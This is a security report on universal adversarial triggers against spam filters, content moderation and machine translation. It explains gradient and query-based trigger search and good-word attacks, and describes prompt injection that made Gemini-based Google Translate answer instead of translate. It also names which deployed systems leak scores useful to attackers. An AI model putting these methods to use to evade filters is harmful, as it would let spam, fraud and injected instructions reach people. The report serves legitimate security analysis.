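# Universal Attacks on Spam Filters, Fake-News Filters and Machine Translation: Security Risks and Defences

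## What a universal attack on a language system is

A universal attack on a language system is a short piece of text that makes the system err on almost any input an attacker adds it to. This report focuses on attacks against spam filters, fake-news filters and machine translators. Attackers can also disguise messages or articles one at a time, but each one takes new work. Once someone finds a universal attack, they can reuse it on other messages or give it to people who could not have found it themselves.

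### How the systems turn text into an answer

A spam filter is a text classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, list sorting mail among their everyday examples. One of the plainest accounts of how such a filter works comes from the programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, counted how often each word occurred in each pile, and turned the counts into a spam probability for every word. Later that year Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, gave the example of "cash". If it occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 other messages, its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral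 0.5 and combines them:

p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

If the result is above 0.9, the message goes in the spam folder.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which is the form used in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). Each word has a weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) describes a version for any number of categories, in which the classifier has one weight per word per category and picks the category with the highest total. A false-news filter can work the same way, with "false" and "reliable" as its labels.

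Neural classifiers replace the table of weights with layers of calculation, so the effect of a word depends on the words around it. They still finish by computing a score for each category and making a decision from those scores.

A translation model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a short list of answers. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the source sentence and the tokens already produced. The program picks a likely token and repeats the step, so a wrong token early on affects everything after it. Mistranslations can have real consequences. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) cite an arrest that followed when Facebook translated "good morning" as "attack them".

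A large language model also produces text token by token, but it can filter or translate from a written instruction. The operator writes "decide whether this email is spam" or "translate this into German", the program appends the email, and the model's continuation is the verdict or the translation. The model receives the operator's instruction and the stranger's email as one piece of text. This allows prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it is processing as if it were an instruction. A filter made of word weights does not have this weakness because it cannot follow instructions.

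### The basic terms

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on such systems. Seven terms are the most important.

- *Evasion* is altering an input so that a trained filter misjudges it, without touching the filter itself. A spammer pads an advertisement with chatty words and the filter lets it through.
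- An *input-specific attack* is a change worked out separately for each message, article or sentence. An attacker swaps words in one false article until it passes, and has to start again with the next.
- A *universal trigger* is a fixed sequence of words or characters that causes a chosen error when added to almost any input. Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that judges how two sentences relate. With "nobody" in front of the second sentence, the model found a contradiction in 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence in fact followed from the first.
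- *White-box access* means knowing a model's internals. An attacker who has downloaded a model can calculate how each word moves its score.
- *Black-box access* means seeing only a model's outputs. An attacker sends test messages to an account of their own and notes which ones land in the spam folder.
- *Transfer* is the success of an attack on a model or task other than the one it was made for. A phrase that Wallace and colleagues found on a small version of the language model GPT-2 drew racist text from a version three times the size as well.
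- The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs, handled correctly before, on which the attack causes the intended error. If a filter blocks 200 spams, and 150 of them get through once they carry the trigger, the rate is 75%.

Published results need careful comparison because researchers measure success differently. Wallace and colleagues counted an attack on a question-answering model as successful only when the model gave the exact answer they had chosen in advance. For film reviews, they reported the model's accuracy before and after the attack. Researchers working on images usually count every changed label, even if the original label was wrong.

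"Universal" is also easy to confuse with "transferable", which describes an attack that works across models rather than across inputs. A trigger can work on every email that reaches one filter and have no effect on another filter. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) makes the same distinction for images, as do Vassilev and colleagues for attacks on language models.

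The two kinds of access are the ends of a scale. Between them, an attacker may know a model's design but not its trained weights, or may have only similar training data. The NIST taxonomy calls these cases gray-box. How much an attacker must know is an old question in this field. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work had assumed perfect knowledge of the classifier, and asked how an attacker could learn enough about it to mount an attack.

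### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion happens when the model is already in use. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by slipping chosen examples into the training data, which makes the resulting model worse. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern during training and the model learns to link it with a chosen answer. The attacker later adds the pattern to any input for which they want that answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

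From the outside, a backdoor looks a lot like a universal trigger, since both are fixed strings that work on nearly any input. But somebody has to plant a backdoor, while a universal trigger exploits a weakness that a model picked up even though it was trained without tampering. Checking the training data for sabotage would therefore not reveal that weakness.

Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate in spam filters, because many filters keep learning from the mail they receive. John Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, found that people used "poisoning" for two things: adding innocent words so that a spam gets delivered, and corrupting the filter's word counts so that it misclassifies later mail. The first is evasion in the sense used here. He also tried a new attack of the second kind on a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. He fed it 341,700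 junk messages, each containing one made-up word, to dilute the weight of every spam word in its records. The share of real spam it caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, letting through 101 more spams. He called the attack impractical, which seems fair.

### From good words to triggers

The first widely discussed candidates for a universal attack were lists of innocent words. Graham argued in 2002 that they could not work. His filter used only the fifteen words that most strongly indicated spam or legitimate mail, so neutral padding would not help. A spammer would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names or work jargon, and these differ for every recipient. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added that the variety of filters in use made it less likely that one attack would work against all of them.

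Early tests with random words supported this. In a 2004 experiment that Graham-Cumming recounts, only 0.04% of spams padded with random words got through. But he also tried the attack with feedback, using a remote image to detect when a message had been delivered. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter.

Lowd and Meek then tested a case that Graham's argument did not cover. They trained filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, one filter for everybody instead of one per person. Random dictionary words made spam look more like spam. Words that were common in news articles and rare in spam did much better: with the best word list for each of two filter types, 112 and 149 added words were enough to free half of the blocked spam, without a single test message. With about 62,000 and 69,000 test messages,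 the number of words needed fell to 29 and 9. (These filters also blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which no real provider would tolerate, though the authors report that a laxer setting was easier to attack.)

Making an attack universal takes almost no extra effort against filters like these, because the weight of an added word does not depend on the rest of the message. A list of words that lowers one message's total lowers every other message's total by about the same amount, though this may not be enough for a blatant spam. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) described an attack that used only one word, exploiting the fact that the free filter POPFile counted every repetition of a word within a message.

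Neural networks offer no such guarantee, because there the effect of a change depends on everything around it. That is why a result on images came as a surprise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, published at a conference the following year, looked for a single faint pattern v that could be added to any picture x. They required that the pattern stay below a fixed size, and that the classifier k change its answer on most pictures:

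P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of pictures on which the pattern may fail. They computed patterns from 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 others. No pixel value changed by more than 10, where the largest value in an average image is about 250. Across six networks the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels. They also transferred in part: a pattern made for one network changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels on another. The authors called such patterns "doubly universal", which is one source of the confusion between universality and transfer.

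Words can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts as pixels can, so Wallace and colleagues left the input text unchanged and added a few tokens before or after it. The attacker uses the model's gradients to search for tokens that minimise its average loss for the wrong label over many texts, rather than on a single text as in an input-specific attack. Adding three nonsensical words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, flipping about two thirds of the reviews it had classified correctly. Behjati and colleagues found universal attacks on text classifiers at about the same time.

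The 2019 paper mentions fake-news detectors and machine translation as places where triggers could do harm, and spam filters as a target for adversarial attacks generally, but it tests none of them. Its experiments cover film reviews, sentence pairs, question answering and open-ended text from GPT-2. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a spam filter or a translator has the same weakness.

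### Why universality might be the greater threat

Wallace and colleagues gave two reasons for worrying more about universal attacks than about others. First, nobody needs access to the target model when the attack is used. An input-specific attack requires new calculations or test queries for every message, while a trigger only has to be pasted in. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) had made a similar point about images, that an attacker who computes a pattern in advance doesn't have to compute anything during the attack. Second, a trigger can be handed to anyone, and the person who uses it doesn't need skill, a model or an understanding of why it works.

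The first reason holds by definition, but an attacker still needs access while searching for the trigger, either to the target or to a model similar enough for the result to transfer. Wallace and colleagues argue that transfer makes this easy, because attackers can train their own model on similar data. But their results are mixed, with success rates from 4.2% to 49.7% when they tried their question-answering triggers on three other models.

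The second reason is a prediction about people, which the paper doesn't test. Lowd and Meek's estimates do suggest it is plausible. They judged that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. If many spammers share a list, the work of testing is spread over even more emails. However, once a string is public, defenders have it too, which makes the effect of publishing it harder to judge.

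### Three things that people call universal

The word now covers at least three kinds of attack, and evidence about one says little about the others.

In the strict sense, a trigger is a phrase found by optimisation. It is often gibberish, and it exploits associations specific to one model. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers have white-box access and can measure success on inputs they did not use in the search. The measured success rates are precise, but they apply to the model tested and may not hold for another model or after retraining.

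A general technique, such as putting invisible characters inside words, is universal in a looser sense. Anyone can apply it to any message, though there is no fixed string to pass on. It exploits the difference between what a reader sees on the screen and what the software processes. In 2002, Graham described spammers using forerunners of this technique, breaking up words with spaces, punctuation and HTML comments. Finding such techniques in real mail is better evidence that attackers use them than any laboratory result, but it is weaker evidence that they work, because the messages people study may be ones that the filter caught.

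Another kind of universal attack is a plain-language instruction that tells a language model to ignore its task or to give a certain verdict. Anybody can write one without optimisation, but it can only work on a system that follows instructions. The evidence for this kind comes from tests on language models. Vassilev and colleagues report, for example, that a small set of fixed requests extracted more than 60% of the operators' hidden instructions for certain combinations of model and data. This kind overlaps somewhat with the first, because researchers have also used optimisation to find gibberish that makes a chatbot comply with whatever request comes with it.

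The distinction matters because real attackers may not choose the method that researchers study most. The NIST taxonomy describes a commercial phishing detector that analyses images of web pages and passes doubtful cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 doubtful cases, researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to get past the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using optimisation.

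## Which deployed filters and translators strangers can reach

Anyone can send text to a spam filter, because a mailbox has to accept mail from strangers. Strangers can also reach the systems that screen social media posts by posting, and translators by publishing web pages that people translate. But access alone isn't enough to attack a system with a universal trigger. How exposed a system is depends on who writes its input, what an attacker gains from an error, what feedback the attacker sees, whether the system relies on the text alone or also uses other signals, and whom an error harms.

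### Mail filters

Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, and its spam filter combines several models. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes two that Google had recently added. One is a large language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that by itself blocks 20% more spam than before. The other is a supervisory model that evaluates hundreds of signals when Gmail flags a risky message and selects a response. The filter also uses RETVec, a component that turns text into numbers for a classifier and copes well with typos. Google (2023) released RETVec as open source, so attackers can study it closely, but not the classifier behind it.

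Gmail looks at much besides a message's text. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the sending server's IP address, the sender's domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users do with the mail. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must set up three authentication standards (SPF, DKIM and DMARC), which help Gmail check that mail really comes from the domain it names. They must also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Gmail limits how much mail each domain and IP address can send, and new senders have to increase their volume slowly. A trigger doesn't change any of these signals or limits. If it gets 10,000 advertisements into inboxes and 100 recipients report them as spam, the sender's spam rate is 1%, more than three times the limit.

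Google gives bulk senders little feedback that would help in a search for triggers. Its Postmaster Tools dashboards show totals for a whole domain, usually a day late, and may leave out days with little mail. The spam rate counts only messages that recipients reported as spam after delivery, so it can be near zero for a sender whose mail Gmail blocks in bulk. Google's help page still lists sender reputation ratings, but Mailgun, an email delivery company, reports that the new version has dropped them. Test messages to a free account are more useful, but each gives only a yes-or-no answer, which may differ for another recipient because Gmail is more lenient with senders in a person's contacts.

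Microsoft 365 similarly combines large and small language models, which classify threats, with other machine learning and checks for forged senders, impersonation and links with bad reputations. Microsoft describes four phases of filtering. The first checks the sending server and domain. The second checks whether senders are who they appear to be, partly by comparing them with the recipient's usual contacts. Models examine the text, links and attachments only in the third phase. In the fourth, Microsoft can remove messages from mailboxes after delivery.

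Even so, filters sometimes block an email on its text alone. Microsoft reports blocking 140,000 fraudulent business emails a day "based on LLM alone". In this type of fraud, known as business email compromise, someone poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment, and the email may contain no link or attachment to check. If the language model had missed these emails, presumably no other check would have stopped them. They are a small part of the mail Microsoft handles, but the part where a trigger would be worth the most to a criminal.

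Microsoft also reveals more than Gmail does, because it writes its filter's findings into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations*, these include a threat category, a spam confidence level and a score for how likely bulk mail is to draw complaints. Anyone with a mailbox in a Microsoft cloud organisation can send it test messages and read the results. The scores are coarse, though, and Chenard (2026), in *What is the spam confidence level (SCL) in Microsoft 365?*, argues that the confidence level no longer decides what happens to a message in cloud mailboxes. When administrators submit a message for review, a language model now explains the verdict, as soumyamishra (2025) announced on a Microsoft blog in *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability*. That feature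 is meant for defenders, but an attacker could become an administrator by paying for a subscription.

Many companies also buy a filter from a specialist such as Proofpoint. Proofpoint's *Stop Novel Attacks with Intent-Based AI Threat Detection* describes a system that combines five models. One analyses language, and the others cover images, relationships between correspondents, known attack patterns and current threat intelligence. An evaluation engine then weighs more than 1,000 attributes and returns one verdict. A trigger aimed at the language model would therefore directly affect only one of the five models.

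Proofpoint's customers can see a risk score and the signals behind each verdict. Outsiders shouldn't see these, but scores can leak through email headers. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint addressed a published warning that attackers could use leaked scores to build a copy of its spam classifier. The company said that the score was an interim one, that most customers also used a newer engine that adjusts to each recipient in real time, and that customers could remove the header. Trend Micro also shows its customers a numeric spam score and the threshold. Vendors have a good reason to keep providing this detail, because administrators need it to work out why legitimate mail went missing, but it is just as useful to attackers working out how to get spam through.

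### What remains of the fake-news filter

Large platforms mostly use classifiers to look for particular violations, such as scams, and models to sort posts for human reviewers, rather than a "fake-news filter" that judges whether an article is true. Professional fact-checkers or ordinary users may then add context to a false claim. A trigger can fool the classifiers and sorting models, but it doesn't work on people.

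Meta moved further towards relying on people in January 2025, when it announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. Under the old programme, outside fact-checkers rated posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta put warnings on the ones they rated false. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the switch would take several months, with small labels replacing full-screen warnings in the meantime.

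Meta also cut back its automated scanning. It planned to focus detection mainly on illegal content and serious violations, including terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations it relies more on user reports, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A classifier that could remove posts will therefore probably scan a fake investment scheme but may never scan a false story about a politician.

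Meta still uses language models to remove posts from the human review queue when it is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER. A trigger that made such a model confidently clear a post that breaks the rules would keep that post away from the people most likely to catch it. The risk depends on how often the model makes that mistake and whether it uses anything besides the text.

Meta's headline figures aren't enough to answer either question. For early 2025, the company reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the US and a largely unchanged amount of violating content. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objects that the January changes also altered what Meta counts as a violation, so the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) added worldwide data on enforcement precision, which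 normally means the share of removals that were correct. Precision doesn't measure the opposite error, a bad post that stays up, which is what a successful trigger causes.

X has relied on Community Notes for longer. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and a note appears if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Because the ranking is based on ratings, strange words in the original post don't directly affect it, and an attacker would need many fake raters instead. In 2025 X began a trial in which AI programs also draft notes. Those programs read the post, but human ratings still decide whether a note appears.

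TikTok introduced a comparable feature, Footnotes, in the US in 2025, alongside its work with fact-checking organisations. YouTube began testing viewers' notes in 2024, and its owner Alphabet told a US congressional committee in September 2025 that YouTube would not let fact-checkers label or act on content. All three companies also moderate automatically, and on TikTok and YouTube pictures and sound matter as well as words. The companies' public descriptions generally don't separate classifiers for false claims from the rest of their moderation, so it is hard to say how exposed those classifiers are.

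This limits what we can learn from laboratory work on fake-news classifiers. A classifier that labels whole articles true or false is more like a small stand-alone checking tool than anything the big platforms describe.

### Translators

On December 12, 2025, Google Translate began using Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models, to better handle idioms and slang in text translation (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). The update started in the US and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Users could choose between the new Advanced mode and the older Classic mode, according to Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot*.

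That article's title refers to a new weakness. People soon found that instructions inside the text could make Advanced mode answer a question instead of translating it. Classic mode was unaffected. Attackers once had to search for a string that confuses a translation model, but they can now try plain requests first.

Google's rivals have also moved towards language models. The German company DeepL announced in 2024 that it was introducing its own specialised language model, and in 2025 Microsoft began to offer business customers a choice between a conventional translation model and a GPT model. Many people now ask a chatbot to translate. These systems may differ in how readily they follow stray instructions, but all of them show the user the complete output at once, and that output depends only on the text and the user's settings.

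Attackers can also obtain whole translation models. Google's *TranslateGemma* is a set of open models that outsiders can download, inspect and train further, which gives them white-box access. Google Translate uses a different system, and The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* notes that Google has not said which Gemini model it runs on. A trigger found on the open models might also work on the public service, but someone would have to test it.

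The motive for attacking a machine translator is less obvious than the motive for attacking a spam filter. A spammer earns money from delivered messages, while a mistranslation helps an attacker only if somebody translates the attacker's text and acts on the result. For example, a contract could lose a clause in translation. But people who use a translator usually want a good translation, so the attacker has to plant the trigger in something they will want to read.

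### Models that many applications share

Google has begun to use Gemini for jobs that separate filters used to do. *Google enlists AI to sniff out fake antivirus warnings and phishing traps* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Google was adding Gemini checks to Chrome's Enhanced Protection to catch phishing pages, fake antivirus warnings and pages that trick people into running harmful commands. That month, *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (Moon, 2026) described a similar plan for text messages. If these features share a model, they may share its weaknesses. But they may run different versions with different instructions, so a trigger that works on one might not work on another.

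Outside developers can get a similar result from a typed decision model, a language model that returns probabilities for fixed answer options instead of writing text. A shop might send it a customer's review with the question "Is this spam?" and the options "yes" and "no", and receive 0.93 and 0.07. A newspaper could use the same model to screen comments, and a charity could use it to sort mail. None of them has to collect examples or train a classifier.

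This also helps attackers. If the provider sells access to anyone, an attacker can buy an account, put the same sort of question to the same model and see how each change to the text affects the probability, without having to probe the shop, the newspaper or the charity. Researchers have already attacked one commercial decision model, Jev. But each application has its own question wording and threshold, so a trigger that works on the attacker's version might fail on the shop's.

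### The five questions, answered for each system

| System | Who writes the input | What an attacker gains | Feedback the attacker sees | Does the text decide alone? | Whom an error harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Any sender | Delivery of spam or phishing | Inbox or spam folder in a test account | No | Recipients, and senders whose real mail goes missing |
| Microsoft 365 | Any sender | Delivery, above all of payment fraud | The folder, plus a category and coarse scores in headers | Usually not, but one model alone blocks some fraud | Employees and their employers |
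| Proofpoint | Any sender | Access to a chosen company's staff | Little, unless scores leak through headers | No | The company that bought the filter |
| Meta's automated moderation | Any account holder | A scam or other banned post stays up | Whether the post stays up | Unclear | Users who see the post, or whose own posts disappear |
| Community Notes on X and Meta | Volunteers, and some AI programs on X | A false post without a correction | Whether a note appears | No, people's ratings decide | Readers |
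| TikTok and YouTube moderation | Any account holder | Reach for a banned video | Whether the video stays up | Unclear, and pictures and sound matter too | Viewers and creators |
| Google Translate | The user, often with a stranger's text | A misleading translation, or other text in its place | The full translation, at once | Yes | The reader, and the author it misrepresents |
| DeepL and other translators | The user, often with a stranger's text | A misleading translation | The full translation, at once | Yes | The reader, and the author it misrepresents |
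| Gemini scam warnings in Chrome and Android | Website owners and message senders | No warning for the victim | Whether a warning appears on a test device | Unclear | The person who would have seen the warning |
| Shared decision models | Anyone who writes to the application | Depends on the application | Exact probabilities, if the attacker can buy access | Depends on the application | The application's users and its owner |

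### Why feedback and reliance on text matter most

Strangers can get text into nearly all of these systems, so the first question, about access, does little to distinguish them. The attacker's potential gain affects how hard people will try, and the potential harm affects how much an attack matters. But an attacker's ability to find a trigger at all depends largely on feedback, and the damage a trigger can do depends on how heavily the system relies on text.

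Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 5, and an attacker's message scores 9. Adding a certain phrase lowers the score to 8.2. An attacker who sees the score knows to keep the phrase and look for another, but one who sees only the spam folder learns nothing, because the message is blocked either way. They can get around this by starting from a message close to the threshold, but that can take tens of thousands of tests, as it did for Lowd and Meek, and a large provider might notice that many messages from one source. A translation gives the attacker more information than a score does, because it shows which words the model got wrong and how.

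A filter might, for example, add a text score to a score for the sender's reputation, each from 0 to 10, and block messages that total more than 8. If the sender scores 1 and the text scores 9, the total is 10 and the message is blocked. A trigger that takes 4 points off the text score lowers the total to 6, and the message gets through. If the sender scores 9, the message is blocked even if a trigger removes the entire text score. Real filters combine their signals in more complicated ways, but a trigger can still change only the part of the verdict that depends on the text.

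Attackers can get around these limits in two ways. They can take over a real person's mailbox, which comes with a good reputation and valid authentication, so filtering then depends mostly on the text. They can also get feedback from a similar model instead of the deployed one, provided the trigger transfers between them.

On these two questions alone, translators look the most exposed, as do applications that act on a shared decision model's answer without further checks. The big mail filters look better protected, but they also face people who make a living by beating them.

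### What operators leave out

Operators leave out details that could change this picture. Wen's post is from December 2024, and newer first-hand accounts of the models in Gmail's spam filter are hard to find. Neither that post nor Microsoft's description of threat classification explains whether the filter's language model writes an answer or only returns a score. If it writes answers, it may be open to instructions hidden in an email. Such instructions can't make a model that only returns a score do a different task, though it may still misjudge the text.

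In 2026 Microsoft began rolling out detection for emails that contain prompt injection. The filter classifies them as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them before AI tools can process them. This protects assistants that read mail after delivery, but an email might still be able to fool the filter itself.

Operators publish catch rates, but these are not much help with rare attacks. Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures hold, up to about 14 million unwanted messages a day could still arrive. A new trigger that let through another million a day would lower the catch rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

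## How a trigger is found and why it works on unseen text

### Adding up weights

Suppose a filter adds up word weights and blocks any message with a total above 0. If a spam message scores +4.0, the spammer can add five words with a weight of −0.9 each, which lowers the total to −0.5 and gets the message through. The same five words take 4.5 off any other message, whatever its content, so they work on every blocked message that scored 4.5 or less. A message at +7.0 would drop to +2.5 and stay blocked, and the spammer would need three more such words to get it through.

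Many filters, however, only record whether a word occurs, so adding one of the five words to a message that already contains it has no effect.

Because the weights add up, Lowd and Meek could compare how exposed their two filters were. They rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam lay exactly 1 above the threshold, so adding words whose weights total −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. One filter used naive Bayes, which sets each weight from separate word counts, much as Graham did. The other used maximum entropy, or logistic regression, which adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the first and −0.63 in the second, so a single feature could supply almost two thirds of the −1 needed against the maximum entropy filter. That filter was easier to beat, even though it missed 31% fewer spams than the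 naive Bayes one when nobody was attacking. Training it to keep its weights smaller meant that attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than the naive Bayes filter.

### Learning the weights from verdicts

A spammer doesn't normally know a filter's weights, but can learn a lot about them from whether it blocks or delivers test messages. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and changes one into the other a word at a time until the verdict flips. The messages just before and after the flip are on opposite sides of the threshold and differ by a single word. If adding a new word to the barely blocked message gets it delivered, that word must have a negative weight.

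This took about 3,100 test messages against naive Bayes and 4,300 against maximum entropy, and 59 and 20 words respectively from the resulting lists were enough to get half of the blocked spam past the filters. The far more demanding search described earlier, which reduced those numbers to 29 and 9, also ranks the good words by checking which of them can outweigh a given spammy word.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied how well such an attacker can do in principle. They assigned a penalty to every change to a message and looked for the version with the lowest penalty that the filter would deliver. If the filter is linear and its features are numbers that the attacker can vary freely, the attacker can get as close to the lowest penalty as they like, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

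Words are harder to handle because each is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the attacker doesn't need to know this for every word. If all changes count equally, an efficient procedure always finds a version that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. On the Hotmail filters, it came within 17% of the minimum in over half of the successful runs and never exceeded it by more than 50%.

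The search still takes many queries. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000. In 16% and 28% of runs, respectively, the attack could not start because changing words in the body of the email didn't change the filter's classification.

These proofs concern disguising one message with as little change as possible, but for a linear filter, what the attacker learns about the weights also applies to the next message. The guarantees don't extend to every kind of filter. Suppose a filter blocks everything except two particular messages. An attacker who knows one of them can only find the other by guessing. This filter would be useless in practice, and Lowd and Meek left open whether any realistic filter is provably hard to reverse engineer.

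### Filtering as a game

In the attacks described so far, the filter did not adapt. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter respond to each other. In one version, the spammer gained 20 points for every spam delivered and lost 1 point for every word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them before the attack and all 481 after it.

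Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that expects the attack. For each message, it works out which spams a sensible spammer would have turned into that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed only 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail, but it relies on both sides knowing each other's costs, and on the spammer knowing the filter completely but assuming it hasn't adapted. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic.

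When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game between spammer and filter for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The innocent words the spammer used most became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once they began to look innocent again, the spammer went back to them.

Lowd and Meek found a similar effect with plain retraining. Adding up to 100 words from their lists to each message cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining with examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. How long this repair lasts depends on whether operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, as Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped.

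### Searching a neural model

A neural classifier has no table of weights to discover, so Wallace and colleagues defined a trigger by its average effect. Write t for the trigger, x for a text from a collection D, and t; x for the text with the trigger in front. The model is f, and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. The loss L is a number that gets smaller as the model gives ỹ a higher probability. The attacker looks for

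arg min over t of E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

where E means the average over the collection. The method also covers systems that write text, such as translators, if the attacker replaces L with a loss that rewards the desired output.

Wallace and colleagues started with a filler such as "the the the" and improved it one token at a time, using gradients to guess which replacements were worth trying. Testing every possible trigger would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens gives 8 trillion three-token sequences.

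A neural model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient tells the attacker how fast the loss would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. The attacker computes the gradient at one position of the trigger for a whole batch of texts and takes the average, g. If the token there has embedding e, replacing it with a token that has embedding e′ should change the average loss by roughly

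(e′ − e) · g

This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current token. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token were (0.2, 0.5), and the average gradient were (−3, 1). A candidate at (0.6, 0.1) differs from the current token by (0.4, −0.4), so the estimated change in loss is −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6. For a candidate at (0.3, 0.9), the estimate is −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, a slight increase. Scoring the entire vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once.

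Because the estimate is rough, the attacker runs the model on the most promising candidates (20 or 40 per position for the classifiers) and measures the actual loss. Beam search then keeps several partly built triggers instead of only the best one, since the best first word may not belong to the best pair. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search made little or no difference for classifiers but helped a great deal with question answering.

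In a linear filter, the gradients for all messages point in the same direction, and the estimate ranks the words correctly on the first attempt. In a neural model the gradients point in different directions, so averaging them keeps whatever the texts have in common while the rest tends to cancel out. If the texts had nothing in common, the search would find no useful trigger, but in practice it usually finds one. When Wallace and colleagues restarted the search from random tokens, the final results had similar losses, which they took as a sign that a model has many effective triggers. Blocking one string therefore leaves others for an attacker to find.

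### Length against stealth

A longer trigger is more effective but easier to notice. On positive film reviews, adding one word cut a classifier's accuracy from about 86% to 46%, and adding ten words cut it to 13%. One word caused more than half the drop that ten did, so an attacker has good reason to keep a trigger short.

Gibberish stands out even when it is short, so researchers have tried to make triggers readable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) penalised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and allowed only certain grammatical patterns, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun. The resulting phrases cut accuracy on negative film reviews to 12%, compared with 9% for triggers found without these restrictions.

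Making the triggers fluent seems to reduce their effectiveness very little, but the phrases were strong opinions themselves, so a reader might agree that a bad review with lavish praise in front of it had become more positive. Wallace and colleagues had barred sentiment words from their triggers for this reason. It remains unclear whether a fluent but irrelevant phrase would work as well.

An attack on a linear filter is easier to disguise. Lowd and Meek pointed out that a spammer can search the internet for ordinary paragraphs that contain many good words. Because the filter ignores word order, such a paragraph works as well as a bare list of good words, though it is longer.

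### Finding a trigger without inside access

Gradients require access to a model's internals, which the operator of a commercial filter doesn't hand out. Attackers have three ways around this.

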